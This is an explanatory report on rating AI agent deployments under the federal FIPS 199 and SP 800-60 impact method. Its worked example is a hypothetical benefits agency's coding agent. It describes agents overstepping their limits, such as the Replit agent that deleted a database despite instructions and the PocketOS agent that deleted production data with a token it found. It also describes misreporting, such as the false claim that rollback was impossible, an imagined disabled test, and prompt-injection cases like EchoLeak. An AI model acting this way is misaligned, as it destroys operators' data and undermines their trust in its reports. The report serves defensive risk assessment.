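# Rating AI agent deployments on confidentiality, integrity and availability impact

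## The federal method of rating impact

US federal agencies give each of their information systems three ratings of low, moderate or high, for the harm that would follow if its information leaked, if someone altered or destroyed the information without authority, and if people could no longer reach it. The ratings determine how much protection the system gets. Agencies have used this method since 2004 for payroll databases, case files and public websites, and it applies equally to systems in which an AI model does part of the work.

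An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as code execution, databases or email. The model, usually a language model, reads the task and chooses an action. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose its next action. This repeats until the task is finished or a limit stops it. A deployment is an agent in use at one organisation, with its tools, credentials, memory and instructions. For security purposes, an agent differs from a simple chatbot because its output can directly run a query, change a file or send an email.

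Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads, which the agent then follows as an instruction. In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency uses a coding agent to maintain the software that calculates payments. An outsider files an error report with a line telling the agent to send claimants' records to an outside address, and the agent sends them. The attack can work because the model receives both the operator's instructions and the error report as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Behaviour is misaligned when a model pursues ends its developers and operators did not intend, without an outside attacker causing it. For example, the coding agent might switch off a failing test so that a faulty repair appears to work. A mistake such as misreading a payment rule is neither prompt injection nor misaligned behaviour, but it could harm claimants just as much.

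### What the law required

The rating method goes back to the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA), Title III of the E-Government Act. FISMA required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards body of the US Department of Commerce, to write a standard by which all agencies would categorise their information and systems. NIST also had to write guidelines on which types of information belong in each category and minimum security requirements for each category.

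NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually known as FIPS 199, fulfilled the first task. Stine, Kissel and colleagues (2008) took up the second in *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories*, which security staff call SP 800-60. The third task led to baselines, the starting sets of controls (safeguards such as access restriction or logging) for each level.

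FIPS 199 is binding for all federal information except classified material, and for all federal information systems except national security systems. State, local and tribal governments and private operators of critical infrastructure may also use it. SP 800-60 is guidance, so an agency may depart from the impact levels it suggests. SP 800-60 repeats the legal definition of an information system as a discrete set of information resources organised for purposes such as collecting, processing, using or sharing information. This definition is broad enough to include a deployed agent.

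Rating is the second of seven steps in NIST's Risk Management Framework. It follows preparation and precedes the choice of controls, so an error in the rating affects every later step. Stine and colleagues warn that an agency wastes security resources if it rates impact too high and leaves important operations exposed if it rates impact too low.

### Three objectives and three levels

FISMA names three security objectives, and NIST defines the loss of each. Confidentiality means keeping to authorised limits on who may see information, and its loss is unauthorised disclosure. Integrity means guarding information against improper change, and its loss is unauthorised modification or destruction. The legal definition of integrity also includes authenticity and non-repudiation, which is assurance that the author of a record cannot later deny having made it. Availability means timely and reliable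 access, and its loss is disruption of access to, or use of, information or a system. None of these definitions mentions who or what caused the loss.

For each objective the agency asks how much harm a loss could be expected to do to its operations, its assets or individuals. A limited adverse effect gives a low rating, a serious one a moderate rating, and a severe or catastrophic one a high rating. FIPS 199 explains the three terms by example:

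| Harm to | Low: "limited" | Moderate: "serious" | High: "severe or catastrophic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mission | Primary functions continue but are noticeably less effective | Primary functions continue but are significantly less effective | The organisation cannot perform one or more primary functions |
| Assets | Minor damage | Significant damage | Major damage |
| Finances | Minor loss | Significant loss | Major loss |
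| Individuals | Minor harm | Significant harm, short of death or life-threatening injury | Severe or catastrophic harm involving death or life-threatening injury |

One kind of harm is enough to set the impact level. A leak that costs an agency almost no money but endangers a witness's life has a high confidentiality impact.

The tests for assets and finances leave more to judgement than those for the mission and individuals. An observer could distinguish moderate from high impact on the mission by checking whether a primary function has stopped, and on individuals by checking whether a life is at stake. For assets and finances, the definitions rely on adjectives. NIST gives no figures for "minor", "significant" or "major" financial loss, and requires each organisation to apply the definitions in its own context and in light of the national interest. A loss of two million dollars might end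 a small commission's main programme for the year but have little effect on a department that pays out billions every month. Each organisation therefore has to set its own figures, and it does best to set them before rating anything, because otherwise two raters with the same facts can reach different levels and both comply with the standard. A benefits agency might set a sum of money, a number of claimants paid late and a number of days for each level.

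The wording on individuals in FIPS 199 is hard for such an agency to apply. A family that loses its home because a payment stopped suffers grave harm even though nobody is injured, and the standard's examples suggest a moderate rating. But these are only examples of an underlying test, which for a high rating is a severe or catastrophic effect on individuals. An agency could reasonably decide that mass evictions meet it.

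### Writing the rating down

The three impact levels together form a security category, SC in the standard's notation. NIST illustrates the notation with a system that a contracting organisation uses for large acquisitions. The system contains sensitive contract information from before the call for bids, as well as routine administrative information. Managers judge that disclosure or alteration of the contract information would do serious harm and that an interruption would do only limited harm:

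SC contract information = {(confidentiality, moderate), (integrity, moderate), (availability, low)}

A shorter form gives only the levels, always in the order confidentiality, integrity, availability. The contract information is (moderate, moderate, low), and the administrative information is (low, low, low). The acquisition system takes the higher of the two levels in each position, a rule known as the high-water mark, so its rating is (moderate, moderate, low).

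An information type can also be rated "not applicable", but only for confidentiality. The usual example is material on a public website, which the agency has already disclosed. A whole system is always rated at least low on all three objectives, because even a server full of public documents has internal functions and settings that need some protection.

### The four steps

FIPS 199 defines the impact levels but does not give agencies step-by-step instructions for assigning them. Stine and colleagues describe a four-step process, which an agency begins after deciding which components make up the system.

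**Identifying the information types.** An information type is a kind of information, such as payroll or medical records, that the agency rates as a unit. The agency lists every type that the system takes in, stores, processes or puts out. The guide supplies a catalogue drawn from a federal model of government business. The model has 98 mission types, to which the guide adds two. It also has 72 management and support types, to which the guide adds four for privacy and a catch-all called general information. Any one system is likely to handle only a few of these types. The constructed benefits agency would find much of its mission under income security, which covers retirement and disability, unemployment compensation, housing assistance, food assistance and survivor compensation. Its coding agent would also bring in support types, such as system development and system maintenance. If nothing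 in the catalogue fits, the agency defines its own type.

For each information type in the catalogue, federal guidance suggests a provisional impact level for each objective, before any local adjustment. Stine, Kissel and colleagues (2008) published these levels in a second volume, which replaced one from 2004. For a type outside the catalogue, the agency returns to the FIPS 199 definitions and works through a short list of questions. Two of them recur for all three objectives: how a malicious adversary could use a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability to do limited, serious or severe harm, and whether the loss would break a law, an executive order or an agency regulation. Because the first question assumes an adversary, a rater who follows it literally will readily think of prompt injection but may never consider an agent that does damage with no adversary involved.

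The agency then checks whether the provisional levels suit its own mission, environment, use and data sharing, adjusts them where needed, and records a reason for every change. The right level can change over the life of the information. In one of the guide's examples, contract information is moderate for confidentiality while the contract runs and may drop to low once it is complete. Policy information may be moderate for both confidentiality and integrity while officials draft the policy. When the policy takes effect, confidentiality falls to low, but integrity stays at moderate because readers now act on the text.

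Adjustments can also be large. Stine and colleagues include a completed form for a control system that distributes electric power to a military installation. Its information type, energy supply, is provisionally rated low for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The form raises confidentiality to moderate and the other two to high, for reasons specific to the site. Sensor readings could reveal the installation's overall capability to an adversary, altered readings could lead to wrong switching of the power supply, and an outage could cost lives. An agency that kept the provisional levels would have protected the system as though its failure could do only minor harm.

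**To assign the system's category**, the agency combines the information types and considers whether the system as a whole deserves a higher level than any of its parts. Stine and colleagues give several reasons for a higher level. Records that are harmless individually can be sensitive in bulk. A system that holds only low-impact information may provide a way into much more sensitive systems, whose sensitivity the rater then has to consider too. A system may also be unusually visible to the public, costly to replace, or necessary to many other systems. The highest of the three final levels becomes the overall impact level, which is high for the power plant and moderate for the acquisition system.

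Mission owners and information owners identify the information types, a system security officer selects the provisional levels, and senior officials help decide the final category. The guide calls for a review at least every three years, and sooner after a significant change to the system or the business it supports. Connecting an agent to a new database or letting it send email would be such a change, and operators can do either in an afternoon.

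### Size of harm, without credit for safeguards

The level measures how much harm a loss would do, and Stine and colleagues state explicitly that the categories involve no attempt to determine the probability of compromise. The agency considers probability afterwards, when it combines the category with information about threats and vulnerabilities to assess risk. In the constructed case, the rater assumes that claimants' records have leaked and asks what harm follows, without estimating how often outsiders plant instructions in error reports or how often a model of this kind misbehaves.

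This method suits agents rather well because it does not depend on the frequency of misaligned behaviour, which is very hard to estimate in a new deployment. The drawback is that a system with a remote chance of failure gets the same level as one that fails every month, if the damage would be equal. FIPS 199 bases the rating on the harm that a loss "could be expected" to cause, so the rater still has to judge which consequences would plausibly follow but does not have to assume the worst conceivable chain of events.

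According to the guide, impact assessment is also "in general" independent of the safeguards an agency uses to mitigate a compromise. For example, the benefits agency might keep a full log and have a programmer approve every change the coding agent makes, but neither precaution would lower the integrity level. The level is used to determine which safeguards the system needs. If existing safeguards could lower it, a well-protected system would receive a low rating, which would call for weaker protection, and the agency could then remove the safeguards that had justified the rating.

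The qualifier "in general" matters because the guide does not always follow the rule. Stine and colleagues note that for many systems the availability level depends on how long an outage lasts, and that damage to a public web page is usually limited because staff can correct it fairly quickly. Both remarks assume some ability to recover, but the means of recovery, such as backups and repair crews, are themselves safeguards. The approach most faithful to the rule is to estimate how long the loss would last if the special protections failed, and to record that assumption next to the level.

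### The state of the guidance in 2026

Both documents are still in force. In February 2026 NIST listed FIPS 199 and the two 2008 volumes of SP 800-60 as final, and a second revision of SP 800-60 as a draft. That draft, *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), cites the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, a later law also abbreviated FISMA, as its authority. It is largely an outline, with notes in place of much of the method and no provisional levels. NIST's stated aims are to deal better with privacy, align the information types with current federal categories, and make the catalogue easier to use, and they do not include AI. A separate concept paper, which NIST opened for comment in August 2025, proposes overlays for AI systems, but an overlay adjusts a baseline of controls after the system has been rated.

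Comments on the draft closed on 18 March 2024. NIST planned to follow it with an initial public draft, but in early December 2026 the document's history still listed only the working draft of 31 January 2024.

*NIST Updates* (Takamura, 2026), a set of slides for an April meeting of federal security and privacy staff, lists the second volume of SP 800-60 as a released dataset in NIST's online reference tool. The dataset carries the revision number of the 2008 edition, so it appears to be the existing catalogue in a more convenient form, not a new set of levels. The slides list the revised second volume as an upcoming publication. The 25 announcements on NIST's *News & Updates* from late June to 22 October 2026 include no new edition of SP 800-60 or FIPS 199. An agency that rates an agent at the end of 2026 therefore starts from definitions written in 2004 and provisional levels written in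 2008, and has to make its own adjustments for whatever those levels miss about software that acts by itself.

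## Setting the boundary and listing what the agent can reach

Before an agency lists information types, it has to decide which components the rating covers. For an agent, the boundary could include only the model, the agent and its tools, or every system the agent can access with its credentials. This choice can change the rating from low to high.

From here on, the example is the hypothetical benefits agency and its coding agent. The agency pays out $40 million a day. Its agent reads bug tickets from the public, looks up claimants' records, can place holds on payments and writes patches to the payments software. It also holds an access token for the production database, the live one the agency uses to make payments. The token is a string of characters that works like a password. The agency counts a loss under $500,000 as minor, a loss of up to $5 million as significant and anything above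 that as major. If payments ran evenly round the clock, $500,000 would equal about 18 minutes of payments and $5 million would equal three hours.

### Where the boundary runs

The harm an agent could cause depends on what an organisation connects to the model, so a rating of the model alone would mean little. The same model could answer questions about office parking or edit payments software. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) describes a way to score security risks from the public code of AI projects, with a four-step scale for impact. But in the experiments every project gets the same impact level, because public code does not show where or how anyone has deployed the software.

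Drawing the boundary around every system that the agent's credentials open does not work administratively. A senior official has to accept the risk of running each federal system, and Stine and colleagues define the boundary as all the components that this official is to approve. Their definition excludes connected systems with their own approval. If the agent's boundary included the production database, two officials would be responsible for the same database, and the boundary would change whenever somebody issued the agent a new credential.

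That leaves the deployment, including the model if the agency hosts it. If an outside company hosts the model, that company's service is a connected system, and it receives every claimant record the agent looks up as part of the text the model reads. A system that a contractor operates on an agency's behalf is still a federal information system, so the agency should check whether the service also needs a security category. NIST's overlay project, called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* since October 2026, may provide more specific federal advice. The project lists single agents and groups of agents as separate proposed use cases, but its only draft so far covers predictive AI.

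The boundary determines who is responsible for which components. The rater also counts harm outside the boundary, because an agent's reach (everything it can read, change or stop) usually extends well beyond it.

### A first pass by information type

The usual method starts from the information in the system. The coding agent handles three obvious types of information, and *Appendices to Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems* (Stine, Kissel and colleagues, 2008) gives provisional impact levels for their nearest equivalents.

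| Information | First pass | Nearest types in the catalogue | Provisional levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | (not applicable, low, low) | Help desk services | (low, low, low) |
| Claimant records | (moderate, moderate, low) | Entitlement events; personal identity | (moderate, moderate, moderate) |
| Source code | (low, moderate, low) | System development; system maintenance | (low, moderate, low) |
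| High-water mark | (moderate, moderate, low) | | (moderate, moderate, moderate) |

The help desk type is only an approximate match, because it covers questions from government employees. "Not applicable" is right for the tickets only if the agency publishes all of them. A claimant who reports a wrong payment may well include a name and claim number, which would put personal information in the ticket. Rating the tickets low is safer and does not change the system's overall rating, which is always at least low.

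For claimant records, the first pass rates availability one level below the catalogue's moderate rating. Stine and colleagues say decisions on benefits can generally wait a reasonable time, but they choose moderate because an interruption to a very large database delays decisions for many people, causes hardship and leaves the agency with a backlog. They add that the impact of a permanent loss might be high. An agency that pays $40 million a day probably has such a database, so it needs a written reason for a lower rating. The obvious reason, that programmers can manage for a few days without the agent, covers only an outage of the agent itself, not the agent taking the database offline for everyone.

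The source code levels match the catalogue, but moderate integrity is only a starting point. For both software types, the guide bases the integrity level on the most sensitive and critical information and processes in the system the code belongs to, so the level can be low, moderate or high. The guide also warns that unauthorised changes made during maintenance can be hard to identify.

The first pass has no entry for payments or for the token. The catalogue lists payments as an information type, provisionally rated (low, moderate, low). Stine and colleagues warn that when an agency's mission includes paying benefits, a payment that fails to reach the right person can have consequences ranging from minor to life-threatening. A rater could still overlook this type because the payment records are in another system.

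### Programs that choose their own actions

NIST left out running programs deliberately. In the fifth footnote of FIPS 199, it acknowledges that an information system consists of programs as well as information, that running programs need protection, and that agencies could categorise them too. But "in the interest of simplification" it assumes that the levels of the information types already show the worst case for the whole system, so agencies don't have to consider the programs separately. Stine and colleagues repeat this assumption on the grounds that agencies have to protect system functions at the high-water mark anyway and that the three objectives depend strongly on one another.

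The assumption is reasonable for a conventional program. A payroll program calculates salaries and writes them to a payroll table. If it fails or somebody tampers with it, most of the harm is leaked, wrong or missing payroll records, and the rater has already judged how bad those would be. A reviewer can also check that the list of information types is complete by reading the code to see which tables the program reads and writes.

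The assumption can still hold when an agent chooses its own actions. Whatever commands the coding agent writes, it can harm the claimant records only by disclosing, altering, destroying or blocking access to them, and the levels cover all of these. Compiling the list is harder, because FIPS 199 asks for the information types "resident on" the system, and payment records are not resident on the coding agent's system. The agent also writes its commands as it works, so no fixed code shows which tables it will touch. It can use the token on any table the token opens, whether or not a repair requires it. A list based on the agent's job description therefore leaves out much of what the agent could damage, and the highest level on an incomplete list may understate the worst case.

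Some actions are also hard to capture in a list of stored information. A payment hold is easy to describe as an unauthorised change to a payment record. But an agent with an email account could send a claimant false instructions in the agency's name, and the claimant might lose money even though no stored record changed and no secret leaked. The legal definition of integrity includes authenticity, so a rater can count this harm under integrity, but only if they treat the outgoing message as information that needs a rating.

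FIPS 199 allows for a correction. In its version of the power plant example, managers raise the control system's confidentiality level because a breach could disclose "system-level information or processing functions". An agency that considers what its agent can do, as well as what the agent stores, is therefore applying the standard as NIST illustrates it.

### Connected systems and credentials

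Stine and colleagues bring other systems back into the rating under "critical system functionality". The rater considers the systems connected to this one and those that depend on its information. They give the example of weather information, which may not be sensitive in general, but air traffic control uses it. The coding agent's token connects it to the production database, and the payments system depends on the agent because it runs the agent's patches.

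The rule requires the rater to consider the sensitivity of those systems, but not to adopt the highest level found there. Stine and colleagues are stricter about shared infrastructure. Networks and similar support systems have no mission information of their own, so their rating is the high-water mark of all the systems they support. An agency that runs one agent service for several offices has something close to shared infrastructure and should rate it the same way. A coding agent with one job is less like shared infrastructure, but it too matters mainly because of the systems it works on. NIST's 2024 draft keeps critical functionality and interconnecting systems as considerations.

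In another footnote to FIPS 199, NIST requires agencies to protect password files and cryptographic keys at a level that matches the most critical or sensitive user information on the system. Stine and colleagues likewise state in the catalogue's text that the confidentiality impact of passwords and keys is that of the highest-impact information the system processes. However, the catalogue lists them under infrastructure maintenance, with provisional levels of (low, low, low), and a rater who copied only that line would give the token a low confidentiality level regardless of what the system processes.

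Both passages assume that a credential protects the system that stores it, but the agent's token opens a different system, the database. It is sensible to rate the token's confidentiality by what the database contains, which makes it moderate or above because the database holds claimants' records. The guide also tells raters to consider how an adversary could use disclosed information to gain control of agency assets and then alter or destroy other information. Someone who obtained a token with write permission could do this.

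The guide does not specify how many connections a rater must follow. FIPS 199 counts harm that "could be expected", which suggests a workable limit. Under this limit, the rater includes every system the agent's credentials open and every system that acts on its output, but leaves out systems the agent could enter only by breaking in. The limit does not cover agents that extend their own reach, though *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, has a code for harmful conduct outside an agent's authorised scope.

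For the constructed agency, the list looks like this:

| Route | What the agent can do | Where the effect falls | Place in the first pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket queue | Read text written by outsiders | The agent's own instructions, if the text contains a prompt injection | Tickets |
| Record lookup | Read claimants' records | Claimants' privacy | Claimant records |
| Payment holds | Stop a payment | The payments system and the claimant | None |
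| Patches | Change how the software works | Every payment that the software handles | Source code only |
| Database token | Read live records, and change or delete them if the token permits | The database and every system that uses it | None |

### Rating assets instead of information types

The list of what an agent can reach includes accounts, powers and people as well as information. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) adapts NIST's guide to risk assessment to agents, in a four-stage method that starts from these assets.

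The assessor first draws a diagram of how data moves through the deployment to find the assets and the points where data passes between trusted and untrusted parts. The deployment's owner then rates how badly the business would suffer if each asset lost confidentiality, integrity or availability, on a scale of low, moderate and high. Each serious impact becomes a scenario that names an asset, an objective and a concrete harm, such as the theft of customer details from the production database.

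In the third stage, the assessor breaks each scenario into an attack tree. The harm is at the top, the goals that must all succeed for it to occur are below it, and the routes to each goal are at the bottom. To steal customer data, for instance, an attacker must both manipulate the model and get the data out. In the last stage, the assessor estimates likelihood. Each goal is rated by its easiest route, and the scenario takes the rating of its least likely goal because all the goals must succeed. Multiplying likelihood by impact gives a risk score from 1 to 9.

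Van hamme and colleagues try the method on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They model a developer who runs an online booking business alone and lets the agent run commands, edit files, browse the web, answer customers' email and query the production database. They identify seven assets: access credentials, messaging accounts, working files, conversation history and memory, the agent application itself, the database, and the platform's users. Eight of the nine resulting scenarios have a high impact, and the ninth, corruption of the agent's long-term memory, has a moderate impact.

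In the most closely examined scenario, a customer hides instructions in an email attachment that lead the agent to look up other customers' records and send them out. The risk score is 9. Running the agent's commands in an isolated container without network access doesn't lower the score, because the messaging tool works outside the container. The score falls to 3 if the developer both restricts whom the agent can email and strips its replies of links that carry hidden data. The impact stays high because these safeguards change only the likelihood, which is consistent with the federal practice of rating impact without credit for safeguards.

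Another scenario involves no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, but the agent writes a database command that cancels every booking of that age, paid or not. Customers receive false cancellation notices, and the payment software tries to refund completed sales. Van hamme and colleagues give this a score of 6 and recommend always considering accidents as a possible cause when an agent can act without confirmation. Their method covers a case that SP 800-60's question about a malicious adversary would miss.

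The case study demonstrates the method on a model business, using expert judgements of likelihood. It does not measure how often such failures happen. Eight of the nine scenarios have a high impact, so the ranking comes mostly from likelihood, which a federal security category leaves out. The accident's score also depends on the convention that each scenario takes the highest impact level found for any cause. The underlying assessment gives accidental corruption of the database a moderate impact, which would make the score 4. A federal rater does not have to choose between these levels, because FIPS 199 sets one level for a loss whatever caused it.

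The asset table would also need more work before a federal agency could use it. Nine of its 21 cells are blank, and six of those concern integrity or availability, for which FIPS 199 does not allow "not applicable". Another is the confidentiality of the conversation history, which could contain any customer record the agent had looked up. The benefits agency can still borrow the table's approach by asking about all three objectives for each row of its list of routes and leaving likelihood for the later risk assessment.

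### Whether read-only access lowers a level

Suppose the benefits agency replaces the token with one that can read the production database but cannot write to it. The rater has to decide whether this reduces what the agent can reach, which may lower the integrity level, or is a safeguard, which does not lower the rating.

There is a good case for treating a write restriction as a fact about what the agent can reach. An agent whose account cannot write to a database cannot change the records through that account, and raters don't treat a public website as a payroll system just because a technician could connect the two. But a write restriction is also a form of access control, which is a typical safeguard, and an administrator could restore write permission with one command.

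In the booking accident, Van hamme and colleagues score a read-only database account as a safeguard. It reduces the likelihood from moderate to low but leaves the impact at high, so the score falls from 6 to 3. Elsewhere they treat read-only access as a limit on the harm itself, writing that in a read-only design, integrity impacts are limited to the text that the agent returns to its user.

The better test is where the restriction operates. If the database enforces it and the agent holds no credential that could lift it, the rater can record it as a limit on what the agent can reach. An instruction to the model, a filter in one of its tools or a programmer's approval operates inside the deployment, so the rater should not count it. The constructed agent's lookup tool, for example, may offer only reading, but its token may permit more. A database permission is also a setting, but so is much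 of the separation between networked systems, and a rater who counted none of it would end up giving most systems in the agency the level of the most sensitive one. The agency should write the restriction into the rating record as a condition and rate the deployment again if anyone changes it.

Even a genuine restriction removes only part of the risk. A read-only account can still leak everything it reads. It can also stop a database. In one OpenClaw scenario, a read-only query that combines every booking with every other booking uses up the server's capacity and takes the platform down. At the benefits agency, an agent with a read-only token could still place holds and write patches, so it could still affect payments.

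## Rating confidentiality and availability

The constructed coding agent received a moderate level for confidentiality and a low one for availability in the first pass. But an agent copies much of what it reads and can stop other systems, so both levels need review.

### Context, memory, logs and credentials

Stine and colleagues tell raters to judge the impact of disclosure for every known variant of an information type and every use the system makes of it. When the coding agent looks up a claimant's record, it creates new variants. The record enters the agent's context, the text the model reads during the current task. The agent may save part of it to memory, the notes it keeps between tasks. If the log includes tool outputs, it contains the record too. The agency keeps the log as a safeguard, but a complete log is also a partial copy of the claimant database, and people without access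 to the database may be allowed to read the log.

The guide's questions about confidentiality apply to each of these copies. Stine and colleagues list blackmail, identity theft, discrimination and emotional distress among the harms from leaked personal records, and conclude that confidentiality should generally be rated moderate. One question is whether disclosure would break a law. Under federal privacy rules, disclosure also includes any access, use or sharing among agencies that privacy law prohibits. If the coding agent passed claimants' records to another agency's agent without legal grounds, the benefits agency would have lost confidentiality even if no outsider saw the records.

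The guide's question about gaining control of agency assets is mainly about credentials. An agent can pick up credentials that nobody meant to give it. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review. The assistant read all the variables on the computer (settings that programs share) and leaked live passwords. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files and exposed production passwords and human resources tokens. A rater should therefore list every credential on the machines where the agent runs, including those the agent does not need.

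Agents can also leave copies of data outside the deployment. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) describes more than 13,000 images that agents had placed in public code repositories, some of which showed customer records and unreleased features. A screenshot of a claimant's page is another copy of the claimant's record and should have the same confidentiality level.

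For the constructed agency, the list looks like this:

| Where the information is | What it can contain | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Tickets, code and the claimant records the agent has looked up | Moderate |
| Memory | Notes on earlier repairs, possibly with names and claim numbers | Moderate |
| Logs and screenshots | Copies of anything that passed through the context | Moderate |
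| Database token | Access to the production database | Moderate, on one condition |

The moderate rating is hardest to justify for the token. Someone who used it to change payment records could cause losses above the agency's limit for a significant loss in about three hours, which would point to a high rating. The constructed agency stays at moderate because the production database accepts the token only from the deployment's own servers, so a stranger who obtained the string could not log in with it. Because the database enforces this restriction and the agent cannot lift it, the rater may count it as a limit on reach under the test for read-only access and record it as a condition of the rating. The agent could still misuse the token to change records, but that harm falls under integrity.

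### Harmless items that become sensitive together

Stine and colleagues warn that information with little or no sensitivity on its own may be highly sensitive when aggregated. A large quantity of one information type can reveal patterns or plans, as can a mix of types that each seem harmless. For example, an account number is more sensitive when stored with the account holder's name. If a combination is more sensitive than its parts, the rater may set the system's level above the level of any information type it contains, and should record which combination justified the increase.

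The guide noted in 2008 that tools for combining data and drawing inferences from it were improving rapidly. Combining data still usually took some effort, because a person with access to an office's email, calendars and files had to know what to look for and search each of them. An agent can search all three, bring the results together in its context and write a summary in answer to a single question. That summary is new information, which the agency has to list among the system's outputs and rate. If the rater only copies the levels of the separate sources, the summary has no rating.

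At the benefits agency, the source code contains the amount above which staff check a claim. The logs show on which nights the check failed to run, and old tickets describe claims that passed in error. Each of these might be low for confidentiality on its own. The combination is moderate, because a summary of all three would help a fraudster get false claims paid, and the agency estimates that it could lose between $500,000 and $5 million before anyone noticed. The coding agent's rating does not change, because the claimant records already make it moderate, but an agent that read only code, logs and tickets would go from low to moderate.

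The amount of data at risk could still raise the coding agent's confidentiality rating to high, because the agent might leak the whole claimant database instead of one record. The agency estimates that writing to every claimant and paying for credit monitoring would cost $3 million, which is a significant loss but not a major one. It keeps the addresses of people in hiding from violent partners in a separate system that the token does not open, so it does not expect a leak to endanger anyone's life. Confidentiality therefore stays moderate, but it would have to be high if the agency moved those addresses into the production database.

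### EchoLeak

The best-known leak by prompt injection concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers office workers' questions by searching their organisation's data. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Copilot can draw on emails, OneDrive files, Teams chats and internal SharePoint documents. The security firm Aim Security found a flaw it named EchoLeak, which let an outsider use this access to extract the organisation's data.

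*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, analyses how a single email could make Copilot send internal data to an attacker. The email contained a prompt injection, and the recipient did not have to click anything. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email together with internal material and follow the planted text. The attack had to get past several protections, including Microsoft's filter for prompt injection. Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by June. Willison (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that he had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products. He traces them to systems that combine private data, text from untrusted sources and a way to send data out.

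The EchoLeak flaw potentially exposed whatever Copilot could retrieve, but nobody has documented a theft. Reddy and Gujral's title calls it a "real-world" exploit, whereas *The Agent Incident Registry* codes it as demonstrated because there is no record of harm to a customer. The difference affects estimates of how often such leaks happen, but not the impact level.

The published severity score is a poor guide to a deployment's federal impact level. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) lists EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, with a high impact on confidentiality, a low one on integrity and none on availability. These ratings describe what an attacker can do to the vulnerable software, whereas a federal impact level describes the harm to a particular organisation. An office whose files contain ordinary personal records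 would rate its Copilot deployment moderate for confidentiality, even taking EchoLeak into account. A law enforcement office with extremely sensitive investigative files would rate it high, the level Stine and colleagues give such information in one of their examples. The federal scale also has no equivalent of the "none" score for availability when rating a whole system.

A rater should start from the most sensitive material Copilot can retrieve for any user, then ask whether a summary drawn from several sources would be even more sensitive. A rater who thought of Copilot as an email tool would base the confidentiality level on email and miss anything more sensitive in SharePoint.

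Leaks of this kind continued after Microsoft's repair. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes SalesBleed, a set of weaknesses through which prompt injection exposed customer records held in Salesforce's software. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on a range of agents in simulated workplaces, where more than 25% of attacks succeeded against even the most robust agent. Attack success rates belong in the later risk assessment.

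### When the agent stops

An agent deployment can cause a loss of availability in three ways: the agent stops, staff can no longer do the work without it, or the agent stops another system. The rater gives each loss a level, and the highest level applies to the deployment.

The harm from an agent outage depends largely on how long it lasts. Stine and colleagues say that an outage of limited duration does only limited harm in most cases, which means a low availability rating. The exception is time-critical information, where serious harm is likely before anyone can restore access. Some information is time-critical only at certain moments. Stine and colleagues ask raters to note any time-critical information and explain why it is time-critical.

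At the benefits agency, programmers can repair bugs themselves for several days, so an outage of the coding agent would usually do little harm. An outage would be worst in the week before new benefit rates take effect, when the payments software needs a patch by a date fixed in law. The rater should base the level on an outage in that week, but the level is still low if the programmers can write the patch without the agent.

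They may lose that ability without any technical change to the deployment. The agency might cut most of its maintenance posts because the agent does the work, or the remaining programmers might no longer understand code the agent has been rewriting for two years. An outage in the week of the rate change would then lead to late or wrong payments, so the level would be at least moderate. Nothing would prompt the agency to review its rating, because nobody would have connected a new database or issued a new credential.

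Stine and colleagues do not discuss reliance on software that does the work of staff, but they suggest a check that would reveal it. As part of a business impact analysis, agencies decide how quickly each system must be running again after a disruption. If a system is rated moderate overall but its owner needs it back within four to eight hours, whatever the availability level of its information types, Stine and colleagues tell the agency to correct the mismatch by adjusting the availability level. For an AI agent, the agency could find the required recovery time by switching the agent off for two days and measuring how much work piles up. It should repeat the test as staffing changes. An outage at the company that hosts the model could also stop many agents at once, which matters when the agency combines its ratings.

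### When the agent stops something else

The most serious losses of availability so far have come from agents that deleted live data. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a production database during a code freeze, although its user, Lemkin, had repeatedly told it to make no changes. The agent then told Lemkin that it could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its rollback system and add a planning-only mode for the agent.

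If Lemkin had believed the agent, a temporary outage could have become a permanent loss. An agency should therefore estimate recovery time by restoring a test copy, without relying on the agent's reports about its own tools.

A deletion in April 2026 had wider effects. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the software for testing. When it found a credential that did not match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It sent the command using a token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage internet domain names. The command deleted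 the production database in nine seconds.

The backups on the same volume were lost too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations.

Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the token had the broadest permission available, which gave access to everything in the account. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway also kept off-site backups for disasters, and it recovered the database. It has since applied the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

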